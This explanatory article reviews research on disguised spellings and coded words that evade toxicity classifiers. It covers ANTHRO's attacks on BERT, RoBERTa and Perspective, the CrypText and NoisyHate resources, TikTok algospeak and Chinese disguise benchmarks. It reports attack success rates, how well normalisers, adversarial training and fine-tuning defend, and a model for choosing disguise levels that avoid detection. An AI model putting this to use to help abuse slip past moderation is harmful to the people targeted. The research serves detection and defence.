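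Le and colleagues argued that attacks such as TextBugger, which generates misspellings by rule, produce many words that nobody writes. To test this, they had each attack generate every form it could for a set of offensive words and checked how many of those forms occur online. For the five most common offensive words, they searched more than 5 billion Reddit comments and counted the forms that at least 50 different people had used. For a list of over 3,000 words, they searched 34 million comments on online news and counted the forms that appeared at all.

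| Attack | Forms of five words in use on Reddit | Forms of over 3,000 words found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (about 16,000 of 29,000) |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (about 11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of about 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of about 19,000) |

The comparison favours ANTHRO, which took its words partly from Reddit and mostly from news comments. Every form it offers occurs in its own collection, whereas a rule-based attack produces real spellings only by chance. A fairer test would collect words from one platform and look for them on another. But this advantage does not affect the results for the other attacks. More than 90% of the forms TextBugger can make from the longer list never appeared in 34 million comments.

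Another reason for TextBugger's low percentage is that it generates so many forms. About 11,000 of them occur in the news comments, not far below ANTHRO's 16,000, but some 141,000 do not. The percentages measure what share of an attack's possible words is real, but not how many of people's actual disguises the attack can produce or how often its search would pick a real one.

### Success against BERT and RoBERTa

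ANTHRO's attack uses the same loop as TextBugger, except that it looks up collected spellings of each word instead of generating misspellings by rule.

Le and colleagues tested ANTHRO on two language models, Google's BERT (2018) and Facebook's RoBERTa (2019), which they had trained to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. For each task they sampled 200 texts and tried to make the classifier accept harmful text as harmless, as someone evading moderation would. They repeated this three times with different random seeds.

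They also ran the attacks against three normalisers: one that removes accents, one that converts look-alike characters into ordinary letters, and NeuSpell, a trained spelling corrector. The attack success rates below are averages over the three tasks. ANTHRO-beta is a second version of the attack that draws from both ANTHRO's collected spellings and TextBugger's invented ones.

| Attack | BERT, no added normaliser | BERT, all three | RoBERTa, no added normaliser | RoBERTa, all three |
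|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| ANTHRO-beta | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| VIPER | 7% | 11% | 100% | 11% |

Attacks that always use the same kind of change are easy to undo. VIPER's accented letters succeeded against RoBERTa almost every time until a normaliser removed the accents. BERT removes accents by default, so VIPER hardly affected it. The version of DeepWordBug in this test relied on look-alike characters and became nearly useless once a normaliser converted them.

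ANTHRO did slightly worse than TextBugger on BERT and better on RoBERTa. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to capital letters. The version of BERT they used converts all text to lower case, so "democRATs" and "democrats" are the same input, whereas RoBERTa treats them as different. A developer could remove part of ANTHRO's advantage by converting text to lower case, but the attack still succeeded 63% of the time on BERT with all the normalisers in place.

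Adding the spelling corrector NeuSpell to the other two normalisers reduced TextBugger's success rate by 14.7 percentage points but ANTHRO's by only 7.5. NeuSpell depends on lists of common misspellings and on random changes to letters, and TextBugger's swaps and deletions resemble those changes more closely than people's disguises do. The search also helps the attacker, because the program tries many spellings of each word and needs only one that the corrector misses.

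The paper's abstract gives success rates of around 83% for BERT and 91% for RoBERTa, which are ANTHRO-beta's results (82.7% and 90.7%) with all three normalisers in place. Under the same conditions, ANTHRO alone averaged 73.7% across both models and TextBugger averaged 66.3%. ANTHRO-beta has more spellings to choose from, which usually helps an attack succeed more often, so its higher rates are weak evidence about the spellings that people write. Comparing ANTHRO alone with TextBugger is fairer, and the gap between their averages comes entirely from RoBERTa.

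The collected spellings also worked as an attack outside abuse detection. ANTHRO changed the output of Google Cloud's sentiment analysis service in 80% of cases and that of its text categorisation service in 93%. ANTHRO-beta reached 86% for sentiment analysis and 100% for categorisation.

### Whether readers find the altered text more natural

ANTHRO's developers wanted its altered text to keep the original meaning and look as though a person wrote it. To compare ANTHRO with TextBugger, they took toxic comments on which both attacks had fooled BERT. Participants saw an original comment with the two altered versions and chose the version that better preserved the meaning. In a separate task, they chose the version a person was more likely to have written. They could also say they could not decide.

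The two groups of participants were workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and professional annotators with long experience of labelling toxic text and hate speech. In the scores below, 0.5 means no preference, and higher values mean a preference for ANTHRO or ANTHRO-beta over TextBugger.

| Comparison with TextBugger | Online workers | Professional annotators |
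|---|---|---|
| Meaning, ANTHRO | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Meaning, ANTHRO-beta | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Human-likeness, ANTHRO | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Human-likeness, ANTHRO-beta | 0.70 | 0.73 |

All eight differences from 0.5 were statistically significant, although each is based on only about 40 to 50 observations. According to the abstract, ANTHRO improves on TextBugger by 50% in meaning and 40% in human-likeness. These percentages appear to be relative to 0.5, so a score of 0.70 counts as a 40% improvement.

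Participants said "stuupid" looked more like a genuine typo than "sutpid", and "faiilure" was easier to understand than "faioure". TextBugger sometimes changed the meaning by producing another word, such as "dub" from "dumb". Some participants drew on what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube, or used a site's search function to see how often people wrote a word. Others considered which word the attack had altered. They found "mor0ns" plausible because people have a reason to disguise "morons", but saw no reason for anyone to write "ewited" for "edited".

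The study supports the claim that collected spellings look more natural than TextBugger's, but not that they look natural in absolute terms. Participants were not asked to tell ANTHRO's comments from real ones, a test that Dyrmishi and colleagues used in their study of word-replacing attacks. TextBugger may have been a fairly strong baseline, since readers in its own evaluation understood its texts almost as well as the originals.

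### Random and searched placement against Perspective

The clearest evidence about the effect of the search comes from Perspective, the toxicity classifier that Google's unit Jigsaw offers to publishers and platforms. Le and colleagues took 200 toxic comments and altered them in two ways. In one test, they replaced a random quarter or half of the words with spellings that ANTHRO had collected. In the other, they let the attack choose. They report the results as "precision":

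| Alteration | Reported "precision" | Fall relative to the unaltered text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | – |
| Random 25% of words | 0.90 | 5% |
| Random 50% of words | 0.82 | 14% |
| ANTHRO-beta's search | 0.12 | 87% |

Precision normally means the share of flagged texts that are really toxic:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{toxic texts flagged}}{\text{toxic texts flagged} + \text{harmless texts flagged}}$$

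All 200 comments were toxic, so the test could not measure false alarms, and precision in the usual sense would be 1 if Perspective flagged any comment. The reported figures must therefore be something else, most likely recall, the share of toxic comments that Perspective still recognised. If so, Perspective caught 190 of the 200 comments in their original form, 164 with half of the words altered at random, and 24 after ANTHRO-beta's search.

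These results also depend on the cut-off above which a comment counts as toxic. Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the cut-off. Le and colleagues do not state theirs. If a disguise lowers a comment's score from 0.81 to 0.79, the comment escapes detection at a cut-off of 0.8 but not at 0.5. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), found that researchers using Perspective often chose cut-offs arbitrarily and did not report them. It also found that the scores do not correspond to severity or to how much human annotators agree.

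Even with these uncertainties, the difference between 0.82 and 0.12 is large. Perspective still recognised most of the comments when random replacement altered half of each one using real spellings. The search was far more damaging, but it chose which words to alter, picked the most damaging spelling of each, and could use TextBugger's invented forms as well as the collected ones. The difference therefore reflects the whole search, not just which words it altered.

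Neither figure estimates how often people get past Perspective. Disguising words at random underestimates what a determined writer can do. In a comment with a single insult, altering a random quarter of the words leaves the insult unchanged three times out of four. If the toxicity of every test comment had depended on one such word, the observed falls would mean that disguising the word hid it from Perspective about 21% to 27% of the time. This estimate is rough, since many toxic comments contain several abusive words.

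The figure from the search overestimates what one person can do by hand without Perspective's confidence scores as a guide. But an attacker with programming skills could prepare disguises without querying Perspective. Le and colleagues also attacked their own BERT classifier, and the resulting texts worked against Perspective too.

### Training on disguises and reading by sound

Le and colleagues tested two ways to defend a classifier. The first is adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data. They assumed a defender would not have the attacker's list of spellings, so they ran ANTHRO's mining method on a separate collection of 34 million general news comments. They used the spellings it found to make one altered copy of each training text, then trained BERT on the originals and copies together.

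The second defence is a small neural network that takes each word's SOUNDEX++ code as input instead of its spelling, so "dirty" and "dirrrty" are the same input. It needs no list of disguises. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three tasks; lower is better for the defender.

| Classifier | ANTHRO | ANTHRO-beta |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75% | 89% |
| BERT with all three normalisers | 63% | 83% |
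| BERT with adversarial training | 35% | 70% |
| Sound-based network | 10% | 87% |

The sound-based network almost stopped ANTHRO, but largely because the attack and the defence use the same idea. ANTHRO replaces a word with one that has the same sound code, so its changes barely affect a classifier that uses only sound codes. TextBugger's forms often change the code. For example, swapping two letters turns "stupid" into "sutpid", which changes the code at $k=1$ from ST130 to SU313. ANTHRO-beta, which could use such forms, succeeded against the network 87% of the time, about as often as against undefended BERT.

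Encoding words by sound also discards useful information. The network cannot distinguish between words that share a code, such as "dirty" and "dirt". Le and colleagues report how well the network resists attack but not how accurately it classifies ordinary comments, so the effect of this loss on accuracy is unknown.

Adversarial training was the more useful of the two. It more than halved ANTHRO's success rate and was the best defence against ANTHRO-beta, which still succeeded 70% of the time. When Le and colleagues altered words at random, the retrained BERT classifier's score stayed fairly steady, while Perspective's fell from 0.95 to 0.82. A BERT classifier without the extra training scored worse than Perspective. The comparison somewhat favours the retrained BERT, because its training data included the dataset the test comments came from and disguises collected by the same method.

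Like the earlier translation experiments, ANTHRO's adversarial training leaves open whether training on human errors helps a model with errors it has never seen. The two collections of comments share no texts, but the same spellings can appear in both. More than half of ANTHRO's forms of offensive words turned up in the attestation test, which also used 34 million comments from online news, so the retrained model had probably seen many of the disguised spellings used to attack it.

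A test on toxic comments alone also cannot show whether retraining makes a classifier flag too many harmless comments. A model that treated every unusual spelling as abuse would get a perfect score, but it would also flag harmless comments by people who mistype or write informally. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, used a test that accounts for such false alarms. They replaced letters at random in both toxic and harmless comments, for example "a" with "4" or "@", and measured how often a classifier scored a toxic comment above a harmless one. All four models got worse as more letters were altered. After further training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, a new model that processes text byte by byte recovered fully, to 86.0%. The researchers listed the substitutions themselves and did not present the test as a realistic sample of disguises,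 but it shows that a classifier can learn to process heavily altered text and still tell harmful comments from harmless ones.

### English spellings, older classifiers and restricted access

Le and colleagues designed SOUNDEX++ for English and caution that it might not work for other languages. Its codes depend on the sounds of Latin letters, so it does not work for scripts such as Chinese. People disguise words in Chinese too. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini detected 91.78% of toxic Chinese texts in their original form but an average of 70.10% after various alterations.

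BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller and older than today's language models, and the Perspective results are also dated. Jigsaw launched its byte-based model in December 2021 for ten new languages and kept the existing models for languages it already supported, including English, so ANTHRO's tests, published in 2022, probably used the older English model. Jigsaw later retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers, as Hartmann and colleagues describe. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Nobody can now repeat the ANTHRO test on the model that produced the original figures. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026.

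Le and colleagues also withheld their full list of spellings because it could help people evade moderation. They offered access case by case through a private interface. This makes misuse harder, but it prevents other researchers from checking how many of the 600,000 forms are real disguises rather than other words or slips. Le and colleagues later developed CRYPTEXT, an interactive system for looking up such spellings and following their use online.

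## CrypText and NoisyHate: a database and a test set built from collected spellings

A large collection of respelled words can be used for more than attacking classifiers. CrypText, presented by Le and colleagues in 2023, is an online database of words mined with ANTHRO's sound-matching method. Its tools find, undo and insert altered spellings. NoisyHate, by three members of the same team, is a fixed set of online comments, each with one word in a collected spelling. Researchers can use it to test spelling correctors and toxicity classifiers on disguised spellings that people really use.

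### What the CrypText database contains

CrypText holds over 2 million words, exactly as people typed them, under more than 400,000 sound codes, or about five words per code. Not all of them are disguised spellings. The database also includes correctly spelled words and counts different capitalisations separately, so "democrats", "Democrats" and "DEMOCRATS" can be three entries. Most of the words came from public datasets of rumours, hate speech and cyberbullying. A program also collects new spellings from Twitter's public stream, for as long as it has access to the site.

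Besides using capitals to insult and repeating letters, people alter words with hyphens ("vac-cine") and emoticons. Le and colleagues found that hyphenated names of religions and nationalities, such as "mus-lim", often appeared in posts that bullied or abused people.

Like ANTHRO, CrypText looks up words by sound code and edit distance. It allows up to three edits by default, while ANTHRO's attack allowed only one. It therefore finds more disguised spellings, such as "republic@@ns" for "republicans", but also more unrelated words.

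### Searching for respelled words

Someone who searches a social network for "vaccine" will miss posts that say "vac-cine". To measure the effect, Le and colleagues searched tweets from November 2021 for three words, first using only the standard spellings and then adding the respellings in CrypText. The table gives the share of tweets from each search that expressed negative sentiment.

| Search word | Standard spelling only | With respellings added |
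|---|---|---|
| democrats | 67% | 87% |
| republicans | 66% | 84% |
| vaccine | 46% | 61% |

Most of the tweets with a respelled "vaccine" opposed vaccine mandates or questioned the vaccines' safety and effectiveness, so a researcher who measured opinion only from standard spellings would have underestimated the hostility.

The size of the effect is less certain, because Le and colleagues do not report how many tweets each search returned. If the second search for "democrats" returned all the tweets from the first plus the respelled ones, the respelled tweets would have to make up at least 61% of the total to raise the negative share from 67% to 87%, even if every one of them was negative. People are unlikely to respell "democrats" more often than they write it normally. More plausibly, the search took a limited number of tweets for each spelling, which would give rare spellings too much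 weight. In that case, the figures show that tweets with respellings were much more negative than others, but not how much a complete search would change the overall share of negative tweets.

Disguise explains only part of the pattern. A platform has little reason to remove a post for naming a political party, so someone who writes "democRATs" is probably expressing contempt rather than avoiding a filter. With "vac-cine", both motives are possible.

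Normalising "democRATs" to "democrats" removes the insult along with the odd spelling. Le and colleagues suggest that a moderation system could treat respelled words as a warning sign in themselves. But someone who writes "suic1de" while asking for help would also trigger that warning.

### Undoing and inserting respellings

CrypText's normaliser looks for English words that have the same sound code as the word in the text and are close to it in spelling. If it finds several, it uses a masked language model, a model such as BERT trained to fill in hidden words, to decide which fits best. For a word $x_i$ in a text of $n$ words, with $C(x_i)$ as the set of candidates, the choice can be written as

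$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w \in C(x_i)} P(w \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$

In "thee dirty repubLIEcans", an example from Le and colleagues, the candidates for "thee" include "the" and "thee" itself, which is also an English word. Both have the same sound code, but the words that follow make "the" far more likely. This step works less well when the neighbouring words are also disguised, because the model has less usable context. Le and colleagues describe the normaliser but don't report its accuracy, so the best evidence on correcting collected spellings comes from NoisyHate.

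CrypText can also insert respellings into clean text. The user chooses what share of the words to alter, such as 15%, 25% or 50%, and the program selects those words at random and replaces each with a random result from the look-up. With 25% of the words altered, Perspective's accuracy fell by nearly 10%. Google's services for sentiment analysis and text categorisation also became less accurate.

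In the ANTHRO study, randomly replacing a quarter of the words had lowered Perspective's score by only 5%. CrypText's looser default limit may explain the difference, because it admits spellings further from the original and some that are different words. CrypText also chooses spellings at random, so rare ones are as likely to be picked as common ones, as in Belinkov and Bisk's program.

### How NoisyHate was made

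A program that inserts spellings at random often produces sentences that nobody would write. Ye, Le and Lee (2025) added a human check in *NoisyHate*. They started from comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity ratings. In each comment, a program found the word that a classifier's decision depended on most and replaced it with a spelling collected from real users. Workers recruited online then judged the quality of the result.

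An earlier version of the paper, *NoisyHate* (2023), reports that the workers saw 2,120 altered sentences. An attention check, which catches people who answer without reading, reduced these to 1,707. A quality check then removed 22% of the remaining sentences, leaving 1,339, even though every inserted spelling came from a collection of human writing. A spelling that makes sense in its original sentence can be puzzling in another, and some of the collected forms may never have been versions of the intended word.

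The released data, Hugging Face's *Noisy Hate Data*, pairs each altered sentence with its clean version. The mean quality ratings run from 3.2 to 5, and the clean sentences are 10 to 111 characters long. One pair is "this is pretty much exactly how i feel damn" and the same sentence ending in "daaammnnn". The two spellings have the same sound code, but they are five insertions apart, so a look-up at CrypText's default limit would not match them.

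Because only one word differs, the data allows a paired test, but a program rather than a writer chose which word to alter. Choosing the most influential word reasonably imitates someone trying to evade a filter, but not someone making typing errors, which can fall anywhere. Even an evader may choose a different word. Toxicity classifiers have sometimes reacted strongly to the name of a religious or ethnic group alone, so the most influential word could be the group's name rather than the insult beside it.

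The text around the altered word is also unrealistically clean. The "damn" example is all in lower case and has no punctuation, but every other word is spelled correctly. A person who writes "daaammnnn" may well use slang, abbreviations and other respellings in the same post. The sentences are also short, so the altered word is a large part of the evidence available to a classifier. In the example, it is one of nine words and the only swear word. A longer comment would often contain other signs of abuse.

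The toxicity ratings are also a problem. According to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, they come from Jigsaw's data, which means that people rated the original comments and not the altered versions. The "damn" sentence has a toxicity of 0.7 in both forms. Keeping the same rating is reasonable for a simple disguise, but a respelling can also make a comment more hostile. A harmless sentence about "democrats" might deserve a higher rating once the word becomes "democRATs", and a classifier that detected the insult would then appear to be wrong.

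### Spelling correctors on collected spellings

The 2023 version of *NoisyHate* tested whether existing spelling correctors could restore the clean word. Their overall accuracy ranged from 0.583 to 0.755. If these figures cover all 1,339 sentences, the best corrector failed on about 330 and the worst on about 560. The gap is too large to be sampling error, which would move a score of 0.755 by only two or three percentage points either way in a set of this size.

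An accuracy of 75% would remove much of the harm from a single disguise, but it is weak protection against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a corrector restores each disguise with a probability of 0.755, independently of the others. An attacker with three spellings of a word then has a 57% chance that at least one gets through:

$$1 - 0.755^3 \approx 0.57$$

With five spellings, the chance is about 75%. These numbers are only illustrative, because a spelling that survives correction may still be classified correctly, and a corrector that fails on one spelling of a word may be more likely to fail on the next.

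The correctors probably had an easier task in NoisyHate than they would have on a social platform. Correctors that use context could rely on a sentence with no other errors, and the human check had already removed the altered sentences that readers found worst. Accuracy on disguised words also doesn't measure the harm a corrector can do by changing words that need no correction. In Peters and Martins' translation tests, automatically correcting Reddit comments made the translations worse overall.

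Engineers have also built normalisers for disguised text. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022), published by Meta, presents one that reverses changes to individual characters and takes fewer resources than retraining a classifier each time new disguises appear. According to the paper, it restored classifiers to their normal performance on attacked text. That result may not hold for collected spellings such as "daaammnnn" or "repubLIEcans", which are more varied than the look-alike characters that are easiest to reverse.

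### Classifiers and the 2022 re-test of Perspective

The 2023 version of NoisyHate also tested BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective on the altered comments. It concluded that respellings by real people still worked as an attack on all three. This test is stricter than random replacement because the program altered the word that mattered most. It is milder than ANTHRO's search, which could keep altering words until the classifier failed.

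When the researchers re-tested published attacks on Perspective in 2022, several no longer worked. Earlier tests with HateCheck, which researchers designed after interviewing organisations that work on online hate, had found clear weaknesses. Perspective correctly classified 68% to 74% of the HateCheck sentences with altered spellings, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers find machine learning models still struggle to detect hate speech*.

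Several older attacks no longer work on Perspective, possibly because Jigsaw trained it on the published examples or similar ones. In that case, it would recognise those disguises but still fail on new ones. Perspective may instead have become better at reading altered words in general. The re-test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it used attacks that had been public for some time. NoisyHate's result suggests that the improvement was limited, since collected spellings still caused errors after the older attacks had failed.

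The same uncertainty will affect NoisyHate. The data went online on Hugging Face on May 20, 2023, and the upload history lists no later changes, while people on social platforms keep inventing spellings. Anyone can download both versions of every sentence, so developers may have included them in the training text of later models, deliberately or by accident. A model released in 2026 could score well on NoisyHate because its training text contained the answers, or because it can read respelled words that were not in that text.

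Researchers could tell these apart by collecting new spellings and inserting them into new comments in the same way. If a model did much worse on the new set, its score on the old one would be misleading. A database such as CrypText suits this work well if it still receives recent posts and records when each spelling first appeared. The fixed set is still useful for comparing models on identical text, but each result needs a date and, where possible, the exact model version.

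Researchers cannot give the exact version of Perspective they used, because Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers. Google released Perspective in 2017, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to the news site OODA Loop.

As of October 2026, Perspective is still running, but it will close at the end of the year. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access or higher usage limits after February and will not help users move to another system. The company attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool. Researchers can still study Perspective's past judgments in a public archive of its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but after the closure they will not be able to get scores for new spellings.

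Some Perspective users have moved to general-purpose language models. On the support forum for Discourse, a program for running online communities, a participant in the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API* wrote that customers now use a language-model feature that does the same work and can apply each community's rules. These models are far larger than BERT, and their training data probably includes many respelled words, which should help. But there seems to be no published test of the leading models of 2026 on NoisyHate, so it is unclear how often disguised words still get past the systems replacing Perspective.

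## Coded words and respellings on TikTok and Chinese platforms

On TikTok, "unalive" means "dead", "kill" or "suicide". Creators adopted it because they believed TikTok would remove or hide videos containing the usual words, and viewers learned what it meant. Researchers use the term "algospeak" for words that people abbreviate, misspell or replace so that automated moderation will not detect the subject, such as "seggs" for "sex". According to iMEdD Lab's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak's grocery store*, the habit has since spread from creators to journalists.

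"Seggs" still sounds a little like "sex", but "unalive" is not spelled or pronounced like "suicide", so tools that search by sound and edit distance, such as ANTHRO and CrypText, will not connect them. Other codes are ordinary words, such as "panini" for "pandemic", so a spelling checker has nothing to correct. A reader or a model has to have seen the code before or work it out from the context.

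### Why TikTok creators use coded words

Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators in June and July 2022 for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*. They first compiled 70 coded terms from news articles and social media posts, then searched TikTok for videos that used the terms and wrote to 198 of their creators. Fifteen of the interviewees lived in the United States, two in Britain and two in Canada. They were 19 to 32 years old, 16 of them were White, and each had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers.

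Most of the creators had started using codes after TikTok restricted a video that they thought broke no rules. When one creator who made educational videos about sexual assault wrote "harassment" on the screen, TikTok took the video down for harassment or bullying, but videos with a disguised spelling stayed up. TikTok also removed a sex educator's diagram of the vulva, while the educator saw hate speech and explicit videos stay up. Creators complained that the system ignored context, acted at random, missed real violations and was biased against groups such as Black, disabled and LGBTQ+ users.

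All 19 used codes for subjects that the researchers considered harmless. Four made videos about sex education, three about LGBTQ+ topics and three about daily life, and the rest covered subjects such as comedy, books and running a business. This does not show that algospeak is usually harmless, because Steen and colleagues excluded videos showing graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism when choosing whom to invite. They were therefore unlikely to meet people who use codes to spread abuse.

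The creators also had to guess at much of the filtering. They knew when TikTok had removed a video or deleted its sound, but often not why. Hidden suppression, or "shadowbanning", is even harder to establish, because videos can also go unwatched without being suppressed. One participant admitted to "speculating" about what TikTok censored. Another had talked openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others thought they needed codes for the subject. A researcher interviewed in the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) said that no public statistics on TikTok's moderation could settle the matter. That researcher's own study found that users of all backgrounds censored themselves, but those who most feared suppression came mainly from marginalised groups.

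There is some direct evidence that TikTok recognizes and reacts to particular codes. When Steen and colleagues searched for their 70 terms, three returned no videos, only a reminder of the platform's rules or the number of a crisis helpline.

Creators had noticed such learning too. Most thought that codes worked but that each one lost its effect as it became popular, so they kept moving to new words, emoji or gestures. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) found in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* that codes helped creators avoid penalties but often got in the way of making good content.

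### Coded words that shield harmful posts

People who post harmful material use the same methods. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set up accounts that imitated teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese short-video platforms, and collected 186,727 videos over six months. Their classifier judged 6.11% (about 11,400) potentially harmful to teenagers, ranging from dangerous stunts to the sexual exploitation of minors. About 11% of these videos used coded terms, such as a harmless-sounding name for self-injury, and 23% contained noise added to confuse detection.

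Even if those two groups did not overlap, about two-thirds of the harmful videos used neither method. Yet up to 96% of the harmful videos were still available a month later, so disguise is at most part of the reason they stay online. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right content on TikTok, similarly found that few of the hateful videos it followed disappeared, even when the hatred was explicit in the words or the sound. It suggests this is because TikTok relies heavily on users to report such videos.

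Banning individual words can also make the problem harder to track. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which platforms ban terms used to promote eating disorders, and users respond with new spellings and with images that only insiders recognise. Banning a coded term affects both sex educators and people promoting self-harm, but either group can replace it with another.

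### Ways of disguising Chinese text

Chinese gives writers more ways to disguise a word than English does, because each character has a shape, a sound and a meaning, and many characters share a sound. A writer can replace a sensitive character with another that sounds the same. The result contains only correct, common characters, so there is no misspelling for software to find, only an odd sequence. A Chinese reader can recognise the intended word by saying the sequence aloud.

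Writers can also disguise a word through the shape of its characters. Many Chinese characters consist of smaller parts, some of which are characters themselves. Writers can put the parts side by side, remove one, or substitute a character that looks similar. They can instead use pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese sounds in Latin letters, or emoji that stand for a word's meaning or sound.

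Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, were among the first to test large language models on such text. They replaced words in offensive Chinese sentences with homophones and emoji, and many leading models of the time recognized few of the altered sentences as offensive. Because the researchers made the replacements themselves, the test covers methods that real users rely on but not the specific disguises those users wrote.

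Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, objected that tests built from rules miss the creativity of real users. They collected 500 offensive posts from the Chinese platform RedNote in which the writers themselves had chosen a word to disguise and replaced it with something that sounds similar. The set is realistic but small, covers only one family of disguises, and lacks the undisguised version of each post needed for a paired test.

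### A benchmark of eight disguises

*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* covers more kinds of disguise with a much larger, generated dataset called CNTP. Its developers took 2,533 toxic and 2,696 harmless texts from an existing collection of Chinese online posts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, marked the toxic words in each toxic post, and a program then disguised those words in eight ways. On average, this changed 28% of a post's characters. Four native speakers checked the results, rated their readability from 1 to 5 and discarded anything below 3, which left 20,087 altered texts.

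Software therefore generated the disguises and determined where they went in posts that people had written. Each text also contains only one kind of disguise, whereas a real writer can combine several.

The researchers then asked nine language models whether each text was toxic. The table gives the share of toxic texts the models detected when instructed in Chinese, averaged here over all nine.

| Disguise | Harmless example | Readability | Average detection rate |
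|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86% |
| Traditional characters | 乐 ("happy") as 樂 | 4.5 | 90% |
| Full pinyin | 汉 as "han" | 4.4 | 79% |
| Changed order | 计算 ("calculate") as 算计 ("scheme") | 3.8 | 77% |
| Emoji | A picture in place of a word | 3.9 | 74% |
| Split characters | 树 ("tree") as 木又寸 | 3.5 | 69% |
| Look-alike characters | 池 ("pond") as 也 | 3.7 | 69% |
| Pinyin initials | 生日 ("birthday") as "sr" | 3.5 | 57% |
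| Homophones | 歪瓜裂枣 as 外挂列早, both read "wai gua lie zao" | 4.2 | 51% |

Homophones caused the models the most trouble, with detection rates from 39% for DeepSeek-V3 to 68% for Qwen-turbo, both Chinese models. Native speakers found homophones easier to read than most of the other disguises, but had more difficulty with split characters, which the models handled better.

Traditional characters did not help users evade detection. They are the normal script in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, so models have probably seen many of them in training. Several models detected more abuse in this form than in the original. GPT-4o, for example, went from 81% to 94%. If this happened because mixing scripts made posts look suspicious, harmless posts that mix them could be flagged too, but the published results do not report these cases separately.

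The language of the instructions affected detection almost as much as the disguise did. All nine models detected less of the disguised abuse when instructed in English, and GPT-4o's average fell from 73% to 44%. A platform that tests a model with one prompt and deploys it with another could badly misjudge how much abuse the model will catch. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's leading models may do better.

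### More detection, more false alarms

Two further experiments tested whether GPT-4o-mini could learn to recognise the disguises. The first fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a few examples. The second left the model unchanged and put ten examples of each disguise in the prompt, with labels and short explanations. The experiments also measured how many harmless posts the model flagged by mistake.

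| GPT-4o-mini | Split characters detected | Pinyin initials detected | Emoji detected | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples per disguise in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

Fine-tuning made the model catch nearly all the offensive posts, but the model also flagged almost a third of the harmless ones. In one of these, the writer admired somebody for running five kilometres a day and joked that the writer's own leg would break. The model classed the joke as offensive.

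Because most posts on a platform are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are toxic, and all 100 use pinyin initials. The unchanged model would catch about 51 of them and wrongly flag 268 harmless posts. The model fine-tuned on 10 examples would catch 99 but wrongly flag about 3,000. With examples in the prompt instead, the model would catch 92 and wrongly flag 395.

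The developers conclude that both methods risk "overcorrection", but the evidence is much stronger for fine-tuning. Adding examples to the prompt produced most of the gain in detection and raised false alarms by only 1.3 percentage points.

Neither fine-tuning nor examples in the prompt taught the model to read the disguised words reliably. Native speakers checked its interpretations and found that, after fine-tuning, it misread 74% of the split characters, 63% of the initials and 43% of the emoji. With examples in the prompt, the figures were 73%, 60% and 30%. The model often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason, perhaps because it had learned to treat unusual text as suspicious.

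### The trade-off between legibility and detection

A writer who disguises more words makes a message harder for software to detect but also harder for people to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turned this trade-off into a model. Let $d$ be the amount of disguise in a message and $U(d)$ the share of the audience that still understands it. They expect understanding to fall along an S-shaped curve:

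$$U(d) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(d-\beta)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how steeply understanding falls, and $\beta$ is the amount of disguise at which half the audience understands. Audiences with more shared knowledge have a larger $\beta$. Fillies and colleagues define a message's "individual majority understandable modulation" (IMUM) as the point where a majority no longer understands it. The "majority understandable modulation" (MUM) is the average IMUM over many messages.

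If $D(d)$ is the probability that a detector flags the message, a writer who wants to reach as many people as possible without detection would choose

$$d^* = \arg\max_{d \ge 0}\; U(d)\,\bigl(1-D(d)\bigr)$$

For example, if 90% of readers understand a lightly disguised message but the detector flags it 80% of the time, the product is 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2). If heavier disguise reduces both figures to 50%, the product rises to 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). If still heavier disguise reduces both to 10%, it falls to 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9), because few readers understand the message even though it usually evades the detector.

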